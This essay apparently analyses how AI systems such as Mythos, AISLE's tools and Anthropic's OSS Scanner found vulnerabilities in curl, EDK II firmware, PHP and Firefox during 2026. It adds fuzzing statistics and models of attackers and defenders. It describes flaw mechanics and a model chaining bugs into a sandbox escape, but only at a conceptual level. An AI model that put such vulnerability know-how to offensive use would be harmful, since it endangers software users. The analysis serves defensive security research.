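This flaw doesn't cause a crash, and neither does the misdelivered note in the echo server. A reviewer would have to compare the settings that libcurl checks with all the settings that matter to find it. The Mythos scan had also covered connection reuse, but AISLE reported this flaw.

A sanitizer would also miss most of curl's recent flaws. By mid-November 2026, the project had confirmed 81 vulnerabilities that year, and Stenberg attributes only 14 to mistakes that a memory-safe language would probably have prevented.

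### An empty list on 24 August

Curl's maintainers accepted no vulnerability reports in July because they needed a rest. Stenberg (2026) says one arrived by email anyway and he ignored it. July's low report count is therefore not evidence that curl had few flaws.

On 24 August, curl had only three vulnerabilities pending for its next release, which was nine days away. Stenberg wrote on the social network Mastodon that Mythos "says it can't find any more" and that Codex Security "shows an empty list". *AISLE Discovered Six curl CVEs After OpenAI and Anthropic Found Zero* (Fort, 2026) reproduces the post. Stanislav Fort works for AISLE, which then ran its own system on curl.

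The next day, Stenberg posted a new score: Mythos 0, AISLE 29. Within days, curl's security team had accepted six of AISLE's findings as low-severity vulnerabilities. According to AISLE, one of the others was a false alarm and the rest were valid but minor bugs. Fort counts all six vulnerabilities among the 29, although he says AISLE reported three of them on 26 and 27 August, after Stenberg posted the score.

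All six flaws that AISLE found were already in curl's code when the other tools reported nothing more, and also during the Mythos scan in May, so new code does not explain the difference. The project's public list, *CVEs*, gives the first version that each flaw affected. Two date from 2015, one from 2020, one from 2024 and two from spring 2025. One flaw bypassed a check on a server's encryption key, so an application could accept a server it should have rejected. The May report had listed this kind of checking code among the areas covered.

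So the empty lists showed that those tools, as the project was using them that day, had nothing more to report, but they were weak evidence about what a different tool would find later.

The six-to-zero score that Fort presents isn't a fair measure of which system is better. Both had searched curl before, and the developers had fixed what they found. Nobody has published how much computing or human effort went into each search. AISLE had also improved its product in late summer, after it had examined curl in June. The curl team's verdicts are still good evidence that the six flaws were real, since the team had no product to promote.

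### A serious flaw three weeks later

On 15 September, Luna Tong at Anthropic reported a more serious vulnerability she had found with the company's new OSS Scanner. Stenberg presumes the scanner uses an Anthropic model but does not know which one. He rated the flaw high severity, a level curl had given to only two other published flaws since 2021.

The flaw was in uploads over HTTP/2, a protocol that lets several transfers share one connection. libcurl keeps a record of each transfer. If the server interrupted an upload at a certain point, libcurl ended the transfer but kept a pointer to its record. The application then correctly freed the record. When libcurl later shut down the remaining connection, it followed the old pointer into memory that now held something else.

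A reader can notice the error only by following one record through the server's interruption, the application's clean-up and libcurl's shutdown. In the worst case, a malicious server could run its own code on the user's computer. Stenberg thinks this would be extremely difficult and that most attempts would only cause a crash, but the project brought its next release forward by two weeks.

This flaw was probably also in the code on 24 August, since curl released that code nine days later and the maintainers hurried to get a fix to users. If so, both Mythos and AISLE's system had recently searched the code without reporting the flaw.

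A week before the 14 October release, Stenberg announced that it would fix 22 vulnerabilities, including this one. Stenberg (2026) writes in *A curl audit by Aisle* that AISLE had by then found 35 curl CVEs in about a year, more than any other group or person ever had. He had asked the company for a full audit, curl's fifth official audit by outsiders.

### Forty-five more claims

Because Anthropic had found the serious flaw, the maintainers thought it would be useful to join the OSS Scanner programme, which regularly scans important open-source projects. On 5 November, they received an automatic email reporting 45 vulnerabilities. Anthropic's system rated one as medium severity and the other 44 as low.

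In *curl on OSS-Scanner*, Stenberg (2026) gives the team's initial verdicts. The team confirmed five findings as low-severity vulnerabilities and classed 36 as ordinary bugs. Three were not bugs. The last was completely wrong, because its suggested fix would have replaced correct code with a version that had the vulnerability it warned about.

The scanner had therefore found real problems in 41 of 45 cases but classified far too many of them as vulnerabilities. Ordinary bugs made up 80 per cent of its claims, compared with about 43 per cent of the vulnerability reports that curl had received earlier in the year. The maintainers had recently become stricter about what counts as a low-severity vulnerability, so they might have confirmed more of the 45 as vulnerabilities under their old standard.

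The results of these searches in 2026 were:

| Date | Searcher | Reports | Vulnerabilities confirmed |
|---|---|---|---|
| 6 May | Mythos | 5 | 1 low |
| 24 August | Mythos and Codex Security | 0 | 0 |
| 24 to 27 August | AISLE | 29 | 6 low |
| 15 September | Anthropic's OSS Scanner | 1 | 1 high |
| 5 November | Anthropic's OSS Scanner | 45 | 5 low |

The report counts are not directly comparable. The five from May included only findings the model had labeled confirmed vulnerabilities, while most of AISLE's 29 turned out to be ordinary bugs.

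### How serious the flaws were

Most of the flaws that curl fixed in 2026 were minor:

| Release | Vulnerabilities in curl | Severity |
|---|---|---|
| 24 June | 18 | 4 medium, 14 low |
| 2 September | 9 | 1 medium, 8 low |
| 14 October | 22 announced | 1 high, 21 less serious |

Stenberg (2026), in *Do minor curl vulnerabilities in the open*, complains that AI models now try strange combinations of libcurl's many options until something unexpected happens. Often no real application would use the combination, or the fault would occur every time and a developer would notice it at once. Fixing such a flaw may protect almost nobody, even if the report is correct. The project has still decided against dismissing every low-severity flaw, partly because someone else in the CVE programme would issue the CVE instead.

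Developers also keep changing the code, with about 11 commits a day, so even a search that found every flaw in curl would soon be out of date. At least two of June's flaws first appeared in the version released that January. But new code accounts for only part of the year's total. All nine flaws fixed in September had been in curl for more than a year.

The number of flaws found also depends on how many people are looking. In late October 2026, curl received about 10 new reports a day, according to Stenberg (2026), in *[Daniel's week] October 24, 2026*, roughly 20 times the rate of September 2025. The overloaded maintainers began handling low- and medium-severity flaws in public, hoping outsiders would help. Attackers can now read about these flaws before a fix is released, a risk Stenberg accepts because the flaws are not severe.

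### How Stenberg's view changed

After the scan in May, Stenberg wrote that the excitement about Mythos had been "primarily marketing". He saw no evidence that it found more, or more advanced, problems in curl than earlier AI tools had. He added that curl was only one program and that Mythos might do better on others. In the same post, he called AI tools significantly better at finding security flaws than any traditional code analyser, and warned that projects that did not use them were leaving flaws for attackers to find.

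His opinion of the reports he receives changed more. In 2025, he was fighting a flood of invented vulnerabilities. By October 2026, hundreds of reports had arrived within a few months, all involving AI to some extent, and he was refusing calls from critics of AI to ignore them. In *ignore the slop* (2026), he calls the reports "typically accurate and correct", though far too long, and argues that ignoring real vulnerabilities because an AI found them would betray curl's users. He also says that the models, like many human reporters, are still bad at telling a vulnerability from an ordinary bug.

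In May, Stenberg hoped to have Mythos and other AI tools scan curl repeatedly until they found no new problems. By mid-November, 18 more CVEs were pending for the release planned for 9 December, as Stenberg (2026) reports in *[Daniel's week] November 14, 2026*. He still welcomed bug reports, but wrote a few days later that the project might reconsider its place in the OSS Scanner programme if the findings remained so trivial.

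## Were the flaws beyond human experts, or had nobody looked?

Curl's maintainers understood the 25-year-old connection flaw well enough to fix it once they had a report, yet nobody had reported it since 2001. Perhaps nobody had read that part of the code with security in mind, or somebody had and didn't notice the gap. It is also conceivable that no person could have found the flaw by reading. These explanations concern attention, detection and ability, and different evidence would support each of them:

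| Explanation | Why people missed the flaw | Evidence that would support it |
|---|---|---|
| Attention | Nobody looked closely at the faulty code | No maintainer, audit or harness covered it, and the first expert to look finds the flaw quickly |
| Detection | Somebody looked closely and did not notice | Experts examined the same lines earlier, and only some of those who now receive the code find the flaw |
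| Ability | No person could have found it | Experts fail even with the right code, plenty of time and a hint |

A flaw's age is weak evidence about which explanation is right. Suppose each careful reading of the faulty code has a probability *p* of revealing the flaw. After *n* independent readings, the chance that somebody has found it is 1 − (1 − *p*)<sup>*n*</sup>. Under the attention explanation *n* is close to zero, under the detection explanation *p* is small, and under the ability explanation *p* is zero. If *p* is 1 per cent and ten experts have read the code, there is still a 90 per cent chance that all ten missed the flaw. Their failure is almost as likely if the flaw is hard to notice as if no person could notice it. It would take about 300 failed readings to make a *p* of 1 per cent look doubtful, and few functions get that many.

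A direct test would use experts who had never heard of the flaw. Researchers would give them the whole program, then the right file, then the right function, and finally the type of flaw, and record when each expert found it. The companies that reported flaws in 2026 mostly compared models with other models, so the evidence about people has to come from the history of each flaw.

### Eighteen years in server firmware

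EDK II is open-source code that most hardware makers use to build firmware, the software that runs first when a computer switches on. In October 2026 TianoCore, the project that maintains it, disclosed a critical flaw in the part that loads an operating system over a network. An attacker who could reach a machine during this short loading stage could run code on it before the operating system started. The fix could take months to reach affected machines, according to Anthropic's *Finding and fixing an 18-year-old vulnerability in server firmware* (2026).

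The code mishandled the length of certain network messages and could write past the end of the memory reserved for them. The echo server would have had a similar flaw if it had reserved a fixed amount of memory for every reply.

The mistake dated from April 2008. Faisal (2026), in *Anthropic's AI Found an 18-Year-Old Critical Flaw Hiding in Server Firmware*, reports that maintainers had since revised the code four times, security auditors had reviewed it and fuzzing projects had targeted it. But it is unclear how closely anyone had examined the faulty lines. Developers usually revise code for reasons other than finding flaws, and in the password experiment, reviewers who were given no security instructions seldom noticed the flaws. Auditors may review a package without reading every function, and a fuzzing project may lack a harness that reaches the flaw, as happened with SQLite's `generate_series`.

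Other facts suggest a lack of attention. The network package that contained the flaw had had no designated maintainer since mid-2023, according to The Hacker News' *Google and Anthropic AI Found an 18-Year-Old UEFI Flaw* (2026), and in February 2026 TianoCore put it at the top of its list of unmaintained packages. The French security company Quarkslab had also found nine vulnerabilities in the package, which became public in January 2024. Quarkslab's *PixieFail* lists running code remotely among the possible consequences. SecurityWeek quotes the company as calling its work a "cursory inspection". Since a quick inspection found nine vulnerabilities, the package had probably had few careful reviews.

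The lack of a maintainer can explain only the last three of the 18 years, though. Quarkslab's researchers found nine vulnerabilities in the package's code for IPv6, the newer version of the internet's addressing system. Developers had carried the old mistake into that code in 2010, but the researchers didn't report it. So at least one group of experts had looked for security flaws in the right area and missed this one, although their inspection was cursory and is weak evidence of what they could have found.

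Two AI systems then found the flaw within about four months of each other. The Hacker News reports that Google's firmware security team found it in May 2026 with a Gemini-based system. Before an engineer sees a possible flaw, the system cross-checks it and tests whether an attacker could reach it. An unreleased Anthropic model found the flaw in early September from the code alone, without crash reports or testing tools. The flaw was evidently not very hard for the best models of 2026 to find once someone had them examine this package. Anthropic took the overlap as a warning that other people with similar tools might have found it too.

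Neither discovery shows that the flaw was beyond human experts. According to Faisal's account of Anthropic's report, the model worked as an expert researcher would, considering what would happen if a message were abnormally large, a case that human reviewers tend to overlook. Considering the same case also reveals the flaw in the echo server, and Miller's group was already finding loops that overran their arrays in 1989. Lack of attention probably explains most of the 18-year delay, and failed detection explains some of the rest.

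### A weakness that PHP's developers had noticed

On 21 October 2026 the developers of PHP, a programming language behind nearly 70 per cent of websites, released fixes for two critical vulnerabilities that could have let an attacker take over a web server without a password. The flaws were decades old, and a person had noticed the weakness behind one of them two years earlier. Sabin (2026), however, wrote in *AI uncovers massive flaw in web's foundational code* that the discovery proved AI could uncover critical flaws that humans had missed for decades.

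The PHP Foundation's *Today's PHP Security Release, and How We're Strengthening PHP Security* (2026) explains how this happened. In 2024 PHP had its first outside security audit in years, also by Quarkslab. While fixing an issue it found, a core developer saw signs of a different problem. PHP limits how much memory each request may use. If a request reached the limit at the wrong moment, PHP could leave some internal data half prepared and later treat it as complete. The developers suspected that an attacker could exploit this, but they found no concrete way to do it, and other issues with obvious harm seemed more urgent.

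They did work on a fix, but each version either broke existing programs, gave attackers a new way to overload a server, or required changes to many extensions that other people maintained. The security team made decisions by consensus and could not agree on a version, so the work stalled and restarted for months. The PHP Foundation calls the delay a structural failure.

On 30 July 2026 the security firm Calif began an audit of PHP under an OpenAI programme. Twelve days later, one of its researchers reported that the weakness let an outsider run code on a server. OpenAI reported the same cause that day, and OpenAI and the security company Wiz later found more ways to exploit it. Fixing it then became the top priority for everyone working on security at the foundation.

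In this case people had found the error but had not worked out what it allowed. Doing so may have been very difficult, since Wiz, whom Sabin quotes, says that it took "an exceptionally complex chain of steps". But the few PHP developers who knew this part of the code well enough had many other duties, so we can't tell whether experts with twelve free days and no AI would have failed. Calif's audit also had a human researcher, and the foundation does not say how much of the work the models did.

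A powerful model was not enough by itself either. The foundation had arranged a scan of PHP with Mythos earlier in 2026, but it credits the reports from Calif, OpenAI and Wiz with making the full danger clear. If the Mythos scan reported the weakness, that report did not make the fix a top priority.

### Mozilla's judgement on Firefox

Firefox 150, released in April 2026, fixed 271 vulnerabilities that Mythos Preview had identified. Mozilla rated 180 of them high severity. Mozilla wrote in *The zero-days are numbered* that it had not seen "any bugs that couldn't have been found by an elite human researcher". It also had not come across any kind of vulnerability that people could find but the model could not.

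Mozilla expects this to remain true of future models, because engineers design programs like Firefox in separate parts so that people can reason about them. It says the old flaws survived because expert time was scarce. Fuzzers cover some parts of the browser poorly. The best researchers find what fuzzers miss by reasoning through the source code, but that work is slow and few people can do it.

The number of fixes fits this account. Mozilla's *Behind the Scenes Hardening Firefox with Claude Mythos Preview* shows 20 to 30 security fixes a month during 2025 and 423 in April 2026. Mozilla had been offering up to $20,000 for a flaw in Firefox's sandbox, the barrier that confines a website's code if an attacker takes control of that code. Brian Grinstead, a Mozilla engineer, told TechCrunch in *How Anthropic’s Mythos has rewritten Firefox’s approach to cybersecurity* that people do report such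 flaws, but far fewer than Mozilla finds with the model. Human researchers could therefore find these flaws, but the bounty had not paid for enough of their time to find as many as the model did.

Mozilla's method was largely a way to give code more attention. Its system assigned each agent a file, in effect told it that this part of the code contained a bug, and asked it to find the bug and write a test that triggered it. Few companies could pay experts to read file after file like this. But more attention alone was not enough. Mozilla had earlier tried GPT-4 and Sonnet 3.5 on high-risk code, and they raised too many false alarms to be practical. The newer agents could run tests and drop the guesses that failed, so detection had improved as well.

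Anthropic describes the flaws that Mythos Preview finds as "often subtle or difficult to detect", a claim about detection that is compatible with Mozilla's. Anthropic's evidence for a larger change comes from comparisons with its earlier models. Mythos Preview differs from them most clearly in what it does with a flaw after finding it. In one case, it combined four vulnerabilities into a single attack that escaped both a browser's sandbox and the operating system's. Such results may well show a qualitative difference between models, but they don't show that the underlying flaws were beyond human researchers.

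### Why a flaw is easier to understand than to find

Mozilla's engineers have spent years studying reports from the world's best security researchers, so their opinion should be taken seriously. But they formed it after reading the model's reports. A good report gives the functions involved, the order of events and the input that causes the failure, which is most of what a reviewer would otherwise have to work out.

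A program with 1,000 functions contains about 166 million possible groups of three. If a flaw depends on how three functions interact, someone reading a bug report about it has to check only one group. Checking every group for one minute each would take 316 years without a break. Experts search much faster because they can dismiss most combinations at a glance, but they may also dismiss the faulty one. A reader of OpenBSD's code might have done this with two conditions that seemed impossible to meet together.

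People also miss flaws that they would easily understand. In the holiday experiment, most reviewers missed the unchecked number even when they knew the code contained a vulnerability, though nearly all of them would presumably have understood the flaw within seconds if someone had pointed to the line. If experts can understand a flaw once it is explained, that rules out only the most extreme version of the ability argument, that the flaw is too complicated for people to comprehend.

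In some cases, Mozilla's view has better support, because people had found similar flaws without help. In recent years, researchers had reported several clever ways to escape Firefox's sandbox by tampering with the templates from which JavaScript objects inherit their properties. Mozilla responded by locking those templates, which blocked the whole approach. In the logs of its 2026 searches, Mozilla saw the models try the same approach many times and fail. The models were therefore at least partly searching where human experts had already searched. This makes it more believable that an elite researcher could have found flaws of the same kinds, though it doesn't show that one could have found each of the 271.

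### Does being handed the right code remove the hard part?

The security company AISLE tested how well much smaller models could recognise two of the flaws that Anthropic had used to demonstrate Mythos Preview. These were the old OpenBSD flaw and a 17-year-old vulnerability in the file-sharing server of FreeBSD, a related operating system. AISLE's *AI Cybersecurity After Mythos* reports that all eight models detected the FreeBSD flaw. The smallest used 3.6 billion parameters (the adjustable numbers inside a model) at a time and cost 11 cents per million tokens, or pieces of text. Another small model, free to download, worked out the core of the OpenBSD flaw.

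If a model that small can recognise a flaw when shown the relevant code, the final step of reasoning can't be very deep. A human expert could almost certainly do it too, which is evidence against the idea that these two flaws were beyond human experts.

But recognising a flaw is only part of finding it. *Are Mythos cyber capabilities overstated?* objects that AISLE told the models which code to read, described what to look for and hinted at the type of bug. Much of what made both flaws hard to find was picking out a few lines from an entire operating system and thinking of the right question to ask about them, and AISLE's set-up removed most of that difficulty.

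Even a perfect detection score means little without the number of false alarms. A commenter on *Small models also found the vulnerabilities that Mythos found* counted 18 correct detections in 18 tests on faulty code, but also 12 false alarms in 18 further tests. That sample is too small to give a reliable rate, but if the same rates held for a program with 10,000 functions, only one of them faulty, the models would flag about 6,700. A person would still have to review about two-thirds of the functions. Giving a model more code to read can also lower its detection score, as happened when Heelan did this with o3.

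AISLE accepted part of the objection, acknowledging in *System Over Model* that its first test had supplied "the right code and context". It then built a simple tool, nano-analyzer, that scans a whole codebase without being told where to look. In repeated tests with models as small as the one in the first test, the tool found the FreeBSD flaw again. It also found new bugs in FreeBSD, which the maintainers confirmed. These are better evidence, because AISLE already knew about the earlier flaw when it built the tool.

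Small models can therefore do some of the searching if a program leads them through all the code. A fair comparison with Mythos Preview would require knowing how many flaws each model missed and how many false alarms each raised at the same cost. AISLE sells a rival product, but it does not claim to have matched Mythos at building working attacks.

Giving a reviewer the relevant code helps more with some flaws than with others. A reviewer who receives a single faulty function still has to notice the mistake. But when a flaw arises from three distant parts of a program, choosing those parts is most of the discovery, so a reviewer who receives them already has most of the answer.

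### Flaws that are hard to follow

Mozilla published 12 of its Firefox bug reports as a sample, and the flaws vary widely in difficulty. A tiny web page could trigger one of them by adding more than 65,535 rows to a table, which overflowed a 16-bit field. Fuzzers had missed this flaw for years, but any programmer can understand it. It resembles the slice-counting flaw in FFmpeg.

Another flaw had been in the browser for 15 years, in the code for the HTML element that labels a group of form fields. The model's test triggered it by combining a limit on how deeply functions may call one another, properties that a script adds to objects on the page, and the routine that frees unused memory. These belong to distant parts of the browser, and an engineer who works on one may know little about the others. A 20-year-old flaw was in the code that converts XML documents into other formats. A repeated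 call could make the browser move a table to new memory while an earlier call was still using the old location.

Flaws like these are more plausibly beyond human experts than the one in EDK II, where the decisive question was simple. Even so, Mozilla's engineers could understand them. Grinstead told TechCrunch that for each bug in the sample, one engineer wrote the fix and another reviewed it. But the engineers had a test that reproduced the failure, which must have helped a great deal, so their success doesn't show how many of them would have found the flaws without it.

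A flaw that leading specialists could not follow, even with a full explanation and a working test, would be stronger evidence that experts lacked the ability to find such flaws. The attack on PHP was complex, but Wiz's researchers understood it well enough to describe the steps, and Rust developers could check the five-line program that Carlini sent them.

Mozilla's argument also depends on people continuing to write programs that other people can understand. The company warns that as AI does more of the programming, code could become too complex for people to understand, and the complexity of its bugs could then grow at least as fast as the ability to find them.

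## What does a clean test result say about the flaws that remain?

Within days of curl's empty list in August 2026, another tool had found six vulnerabilities in the same code. Still, if a search that would probably have found a certain kind of flaw finds none, the program is less likely to contain one. It is hard to work out how likely the search was to find that kind of flaw.

### The chance that the next input shows something new

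*STADS* (Böhme, 2018) borrows a method from ecology to estimate what a fuzzer has missed. An ecologist who catches insects in a rainforest never catches every species and has to estimate how many are missing. Böhme treats a fuzzer's inputs as the insects and the program's different behaviours as the species. For the fuzzer AFL, a behaviour is roughly the path an input takes through the program, together with whether the program crashed.

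Suppose a fuzzer has run *n* inputs, and *f*<sub>1</sub> behaviours have appeared exactly once. The chance that the next input shows a new behaviour is about *f*<sub>1</sub>/*n*, according to the Good-Turing estimate.

To see why, we can shuffle the *n* inputs and look at the last one. Its behaviour is new only if no other input showed it, so it must be one of the *f*<sub>1</sub> behaviours that appeared once. Each input is equally likely to come last, so the chance of this is *f*<sub>1</sub>/*n*. The next input the fuzzer generates is in almost the same position, so its chance of showing new behaviour is about *f*<sub>1</sub>/*n* too.

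If 20 behaviours have appeared exactly once in a billion inputs, the estimated chance that the next input produces a new behaviour is 20 divided by a billion, or 2 in 100 million. If the program has never crashed, a crash would be a new behaviour, so the chance that the next input causes one is at most about the same. This small chance adds up over a long campaign. At the pace of SQLite's own fuzzer, about ten new behaviours would appear in the first day.

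Böhme tried the method on libjpeg-turbo, an image library that many browsers use. He ran AFL on it for a week with Address Sanitizer, and the library never crashed.

| Time | Inputs | Paths found | Paths seen exactly once | Chance that the next input takes a new path |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 12 hours | 63.6 million | 4,944 | 447 | 7 in a million |
| 24 hours | 124.8 million | about 5,100 | 95 | 8 in 10 million |

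Without the estimate, a tester would have had little way to judge how rare new paths had become. AFL displays the time since it last found a new path, but this was 18 minutes at the 12-hour mark and only 31 seconds at the 24-hour mark, even though new paths were much rarer by then.

A related formula estimates how many paths the fuzzer has yet to find. It divides the square of *f*<sub>1</sub> by twice the number of paths seen exactly twice. After 12 hours there were 70 such paths, so the formula gives 447<sup>2</sup>/140, or about 1,430 missing paths and 6,370 in all. After 24 hours, it gives a total of about 5,200. By the end of the week AFL had found 5,392, so the first total was probably too high and the second was certainly too low. Such rough estimates can still help a tester decide when to stop.

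### What the estimate leaves out

The estimate applies only to inputs generated the way this fuzzer generates them. Böhme states in a footnote that all his statistical claims hold only for inputs that AFL can generate from its starting files and mutations. The estimate therefore excludes flaws in code that the harness never reaches, as well as the libxml2 flaw that needs a larger input than AFL can generate. It also excludes a flaw that gives users other people's notes, because the fuzzer records those runs as normal.

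Attackers also choose their inputs deliberately. Hardly any of the videos a fuzzer generates will have 65,536 slices in a frame, but someone who has read FFmpeg's code can make one. A low chance of triggering a flaw with a random input therefore doesn't mean that an attack is unlikely.

The estimate can be wrong even for the fuzzer's own inputs. The shuffling argument holds only if the fuzzer chooses its inputs the same way throughout, but a coverage-guided fuzzer builds on what it has found, so its chance of reaching a particular error can rise during the campaign. This did little harm to the estimates in Böhme's first tests, on six programs. But Böhme, Liyanage and Wüstholz (2021), in *Estimating Residual Risk in Greybox Fuzzing*, found that estimates designed for fuzzers without feedback substantially understate the risk in coverage-guided fuzzing. An engineer who stops when the estimated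 risk is acceptable might need a campaign many times longer to bring the real risk down to that level.

Heartbleed may be an example, since AFL probably became much more likely to find it after keeping its first harmless heartbeat.

Lee and Böhme (2025) show in *Dependency-aware Residual Risk Analysis* that the estimate can also be too high when testers count pieces of code instead of whole paths. In their invented example, the 100th run reaches a new part of the program and executes about a thousand new pieces of code. The number of pieces seen exactly once jumps from 4 to 1,021, and dividing that by the 100 runs gives an impossible probability of more than 10. Lee and Böhme instead count the runs that contain at least one such piece. There are three, so the estimate is 3 per cent. On eight real programs, their method's typical error was a fifth of the older method's.

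A tester who reports a remaining risk of 2 in 100 million should therefore name the fuzzer, harness and sanitizer that produced the figure, and still treat it as a rough estimate.

### Why more machines find few new flaws

After a clean result, a company could pay to run the same fuzzer on more machines. Böhme and Falk (2020), in *Fuzzing*, studied what the extra machines would add. They used more than four years of processor time to fuzz almost 300 open-source programs with two popular fuzzers, AFL and LibFuzzer. Most of the programs came from OSS-Fuzz, and another 25 each contained at least one known vulnerability.

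They simulated thousands of computers by recording when each discovery happened in an ordinary campaign and dividing each time by the number of machines. A crash in the 64th minute on one machine, for example, counted as a crash in the first minute on 64 machines. This is optimistic, because real machines lose time sharing what they find.

The fuzzers found the same flaws much faster with more machines. One machine took almost six hours to produce crashes in 166 of the OSS-Fuzz campaigns, and 512 machines would have done it in under a minute. But each doubling of the machines added roughly the same number of new vulnerabilities, so a steady increase in discoveries required exponentially more machines. On the 25 programs with known vulnerabilities, this rule explained at least 97 per cent of the variation in the average results.

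This is because flaws differ enormously in how hard they are to trigger. As with repeated readings of code, if each input has a chance *p* of triggering a flaw, the chance that *n* inputs find it is 1 − (1 − *p*)<sup>*n*</sup>. This is close to zero when *n* is far below 1/*p* and close to one when *n* is far above it. Suppose a program has many flaws, and one input in 1,000 triggers the easiest, one in 2,000 the next, one in 4,000 the one after that, and so on. Each time the fuzzer doubles its inputs, it becomes likely to find about one more flaw, so finding ten more takes 1,024 times as many inputs.

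Böhme and Falk imagine that Google fuzzes its software on 25,000 machines for a month and finds nothing. It then uses 100 times as many machines and finds five critical flaws. Once Google has fixed them, an attacker with the same fuzzer would need 250 million machines, another hundredfold increase, to find five more in a month.

That makes the clean result valuable against an attacker who uses the same tool. It also means extra fuzzing time soon adds little assurance. After a year of clean fuzzing, a second year only doubles the total time.

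The rule is a pattern observed in the data, and it fails if all the flaws are equally hard to find. Böhme and Falk offer their simulation as an explanation, not a proof. Some programs did worse than the rule predicts. In Wireshark, for example, 64 machines covered no more code in 45 minutes than eight did. In libxml2, coverage suddenly began to rise faster after a long slow period, so a slowdown does not rule out later gains.

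When Böhme and Falk asked practitioners on Twitter what the results meant, several said that one should build a better fuzzer instead of running more copies of the old one. Cornelius Aschermann, a fuzzing researcher, pointed out that how hard a bug is to find depends on the fuzzer, and that better mutations and feedback can reduce the effort needed to reach it by orders of magnitude.

### Why a different searcher changes the picture

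A simple model shows how large the effect can be. Its numbers are invented.

A program contains 100 flaws. A fuzzer finds each of 95 easy flaws at an average rate of once per 1,000 hours, and each of the other five at a rate of once per 100 million hours. After *t* hours, the chance that a flaw with rate *r* is still there is e<sup>−*rt*</sup>, which gives these averages:

| Hours of fuzzing | Easy flaws left | Hard flaws left |
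|---|---|---|
| 0 | 95 | 5 |
| 1,000 | 35 | 5 |
| 5,000 | 0.6 | 5 |
| 10,000 | 0.004 | 5 |
| 100,000 | 0 | 4.995 |

The fuzzer typically finds the last easy flaw after about 5,000 hours. It will almost certainly find nothing in the remaining 95,000 hours, which is nearly 11 years on one machine. The developers have fixed 95 per cent of the flaws, and on this evidence they could reasonably think they had fixed them all. But the fuzzer would need another 20 million hours on average to find the next flaw.

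Now suppose a different searcher finds each of the five remaining flaws at a rate of once per 100 hours. On average, it finds the first one after 20 hours. After 300 hours, the chance that it has found any given flaw is 1 − e<sup>−3</sup>, or about 95 per cent, so it has probably found four or all five.

The fuzzer worked properly, and the developers were right that more fuzzing would find almost nothing. But they would be wrong to treat this as a fact about the program alone, because it also depends on the fuzzer. The 100,000 clean hours are excellent evidence against another easy flaw, since the fuzzer would almost certainly have found it in that time. They are almost no evidence against a sixth hard flaw, because the fuzzer had a 99.9 per cent chance of missing it.

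Even after the second searcher stops finding flaws, some may remain that neither searcher is good at finding. The second searcher may also be worse than the fuzzer at finding the 95 easy flaws, which is a reason to keep using both.

Nobody knows the real rates for a program such as curl, and they probably don't fall into two neat groups. But the model fits the SQLite flaw that Big Sleep found and AFL missed, and the planted flaws in the AI Cyber Challenge that only the competing systems found. In both cases the new searchers could read the code and work out what an unusual input would have to contain, so speed wasn't their only advantage.

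### Anderson's attacker and defender

The flaws that a defender misses matter most if an attacker finds them. In *Why Information Security is Hard* (2001), the Cambridge security researcher Ross Anderson used a similar model to argue that attackers have a large advantage. He imagined an operating system with a million bugs, each of which takes a billion hours of testing to find on average. A lone attacker can spend 1,000 hours a year looking. A defender with the source code, dozens of experts and help from other governments gets 10 million hours of testing.

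Anderson's published results do not follow from these figures:

| After one year | As Anderson printed it | Recalculated from his inputs |
|---|---|---|
| Bugs that the attacker finds | 1 | 1 |
| Bugs that the defender finds | 100,000 | 10,000 |
| Chance that the defender has found the attacker's bug | 10% | 1% |

With a million bugs, each found once in a billion hours of testing, a tester finds a bug about every 1,000 hours. Ten million hours produce about 10,000 bugs, or 1 per cent of the total. Anderson's printed results would be right for a defender with 100 million hours. He also wrote that the defender would find the attacker's bug within ten years, but with his inputs the chance is only about 10 per cent. By then the attacker would have about ten bugs.

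The correction strengthens his conclusion. The defender does 10,000 times as much work as the attacker and still probably hasn't found the attacker's one bug. The defender has to find nearly every flaw, because the attacker needs only one that was missed.

Anderson considered what might reduce the attacker's advantage. If only 1 per cent of the bugs matter for security, the attacker needs about 100 helpers to find one in a year, which still takes far fewer resources than the defence. A single change, such as a new compiler that prevents a common kind of memory-safety error, can sometimes remove many flaws at once. Developers can also make the security-critical part of the system small enough that they can find all its bugs, although he thought commercial pressure made this unlikely.

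His model assumes that every bug is equally hard to find and that different people find different ones. But searchers with similar tools often find the same flaw, as Google and Anthropic did in EDK II. This overlap helps the defender, who is then more likely to find the flaw the attacker would have found.

The model also covers the case where both sides get the same faster tool. If the tool makes each hour of searching 100 times as productive, the attacker finds about 100 bugs a year. The defender finds 63 per cent of the million, which leaves about 37 of the attacker's bugs unknown to the defender, so the attacker is much better off than before. If the tool makes each hour 1,000 times as productive, the attacker finds about 1,000 bugs, but the defender finds all but about 45 of the million. The chance that the defender has missed even one of the attacker's bugs is then only about 4 per cent.

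On these assumptions, better tools help the attacker at first and the defender later. But the defender benefits only after fixing the bugs, and no software company could fix almost a million in a year. Developers had fixed only a quarter of the flaws that Anthropic reported after an outside review, so attackers could keep the advantage long after the defenders' tools have become good enough.

### Does the supply of flaws run out?

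Whether finding flaws makes a program safer depends on how many are left. Each fix is noticeable progress toward removing them all if there are only a few hundred, but hardly changes an attacker's chances if there are a million.

In *Is Finding Security Holes a Good Idea?* (2005), Rescorla looked for signs that programs were running out of undiscovered flaws. If they were, people should find fewer new flaws in a release over time as developers fix the known ones. He examined 307 vulnerabilities in particular releases of Windows NT, Solaris, FreeBSD and Red Hat Linux, and found no statistically significant trend in discoveries for any of the four. He then grouped a larger set of flaws by the year in which they first appeared in a program. Of the groups from 1997 to 2000, only the one from 1999 showed a clear decline in discoveries.

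Rescorla concluded that the data could not rule out a constant rate of discovery, which is weaker than showing that the rate was constant. He had looked for a decline and not found one, which is itself a kind of clean result. But FreeBSD had only 39 vulnerabilities in the sample, so a real decline could easily have gone unnoticed.

In *Milk or Wine* (2006), Ozment and Schechter then studied OpenBSD, whose developers had long given priority to security. They found 140 vulnerabilities across fifteen versions released over seven and a half years, 87 of which were already in the first version. Since that version, 61 per cent of the code in the last one had not changed. This gave them a large body of old code in which developers kept fixing flaws.

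Reports of these old flaws became rarer. Developers fixed 55 of the 87 during the first seven releases, which each lasted about six months, and the other 32 during the next eight. The decline was statistically strong but slow, and the median lifetime of the old flaws was at least 2.6 years. *Does OpenBSD and Firefox's Security Improve with Time?*, by Shi, Zou and colleagues, later extended the OpenBSD data to 2020, added nine years of Firefox data, and found that both became less vulnerable with time.

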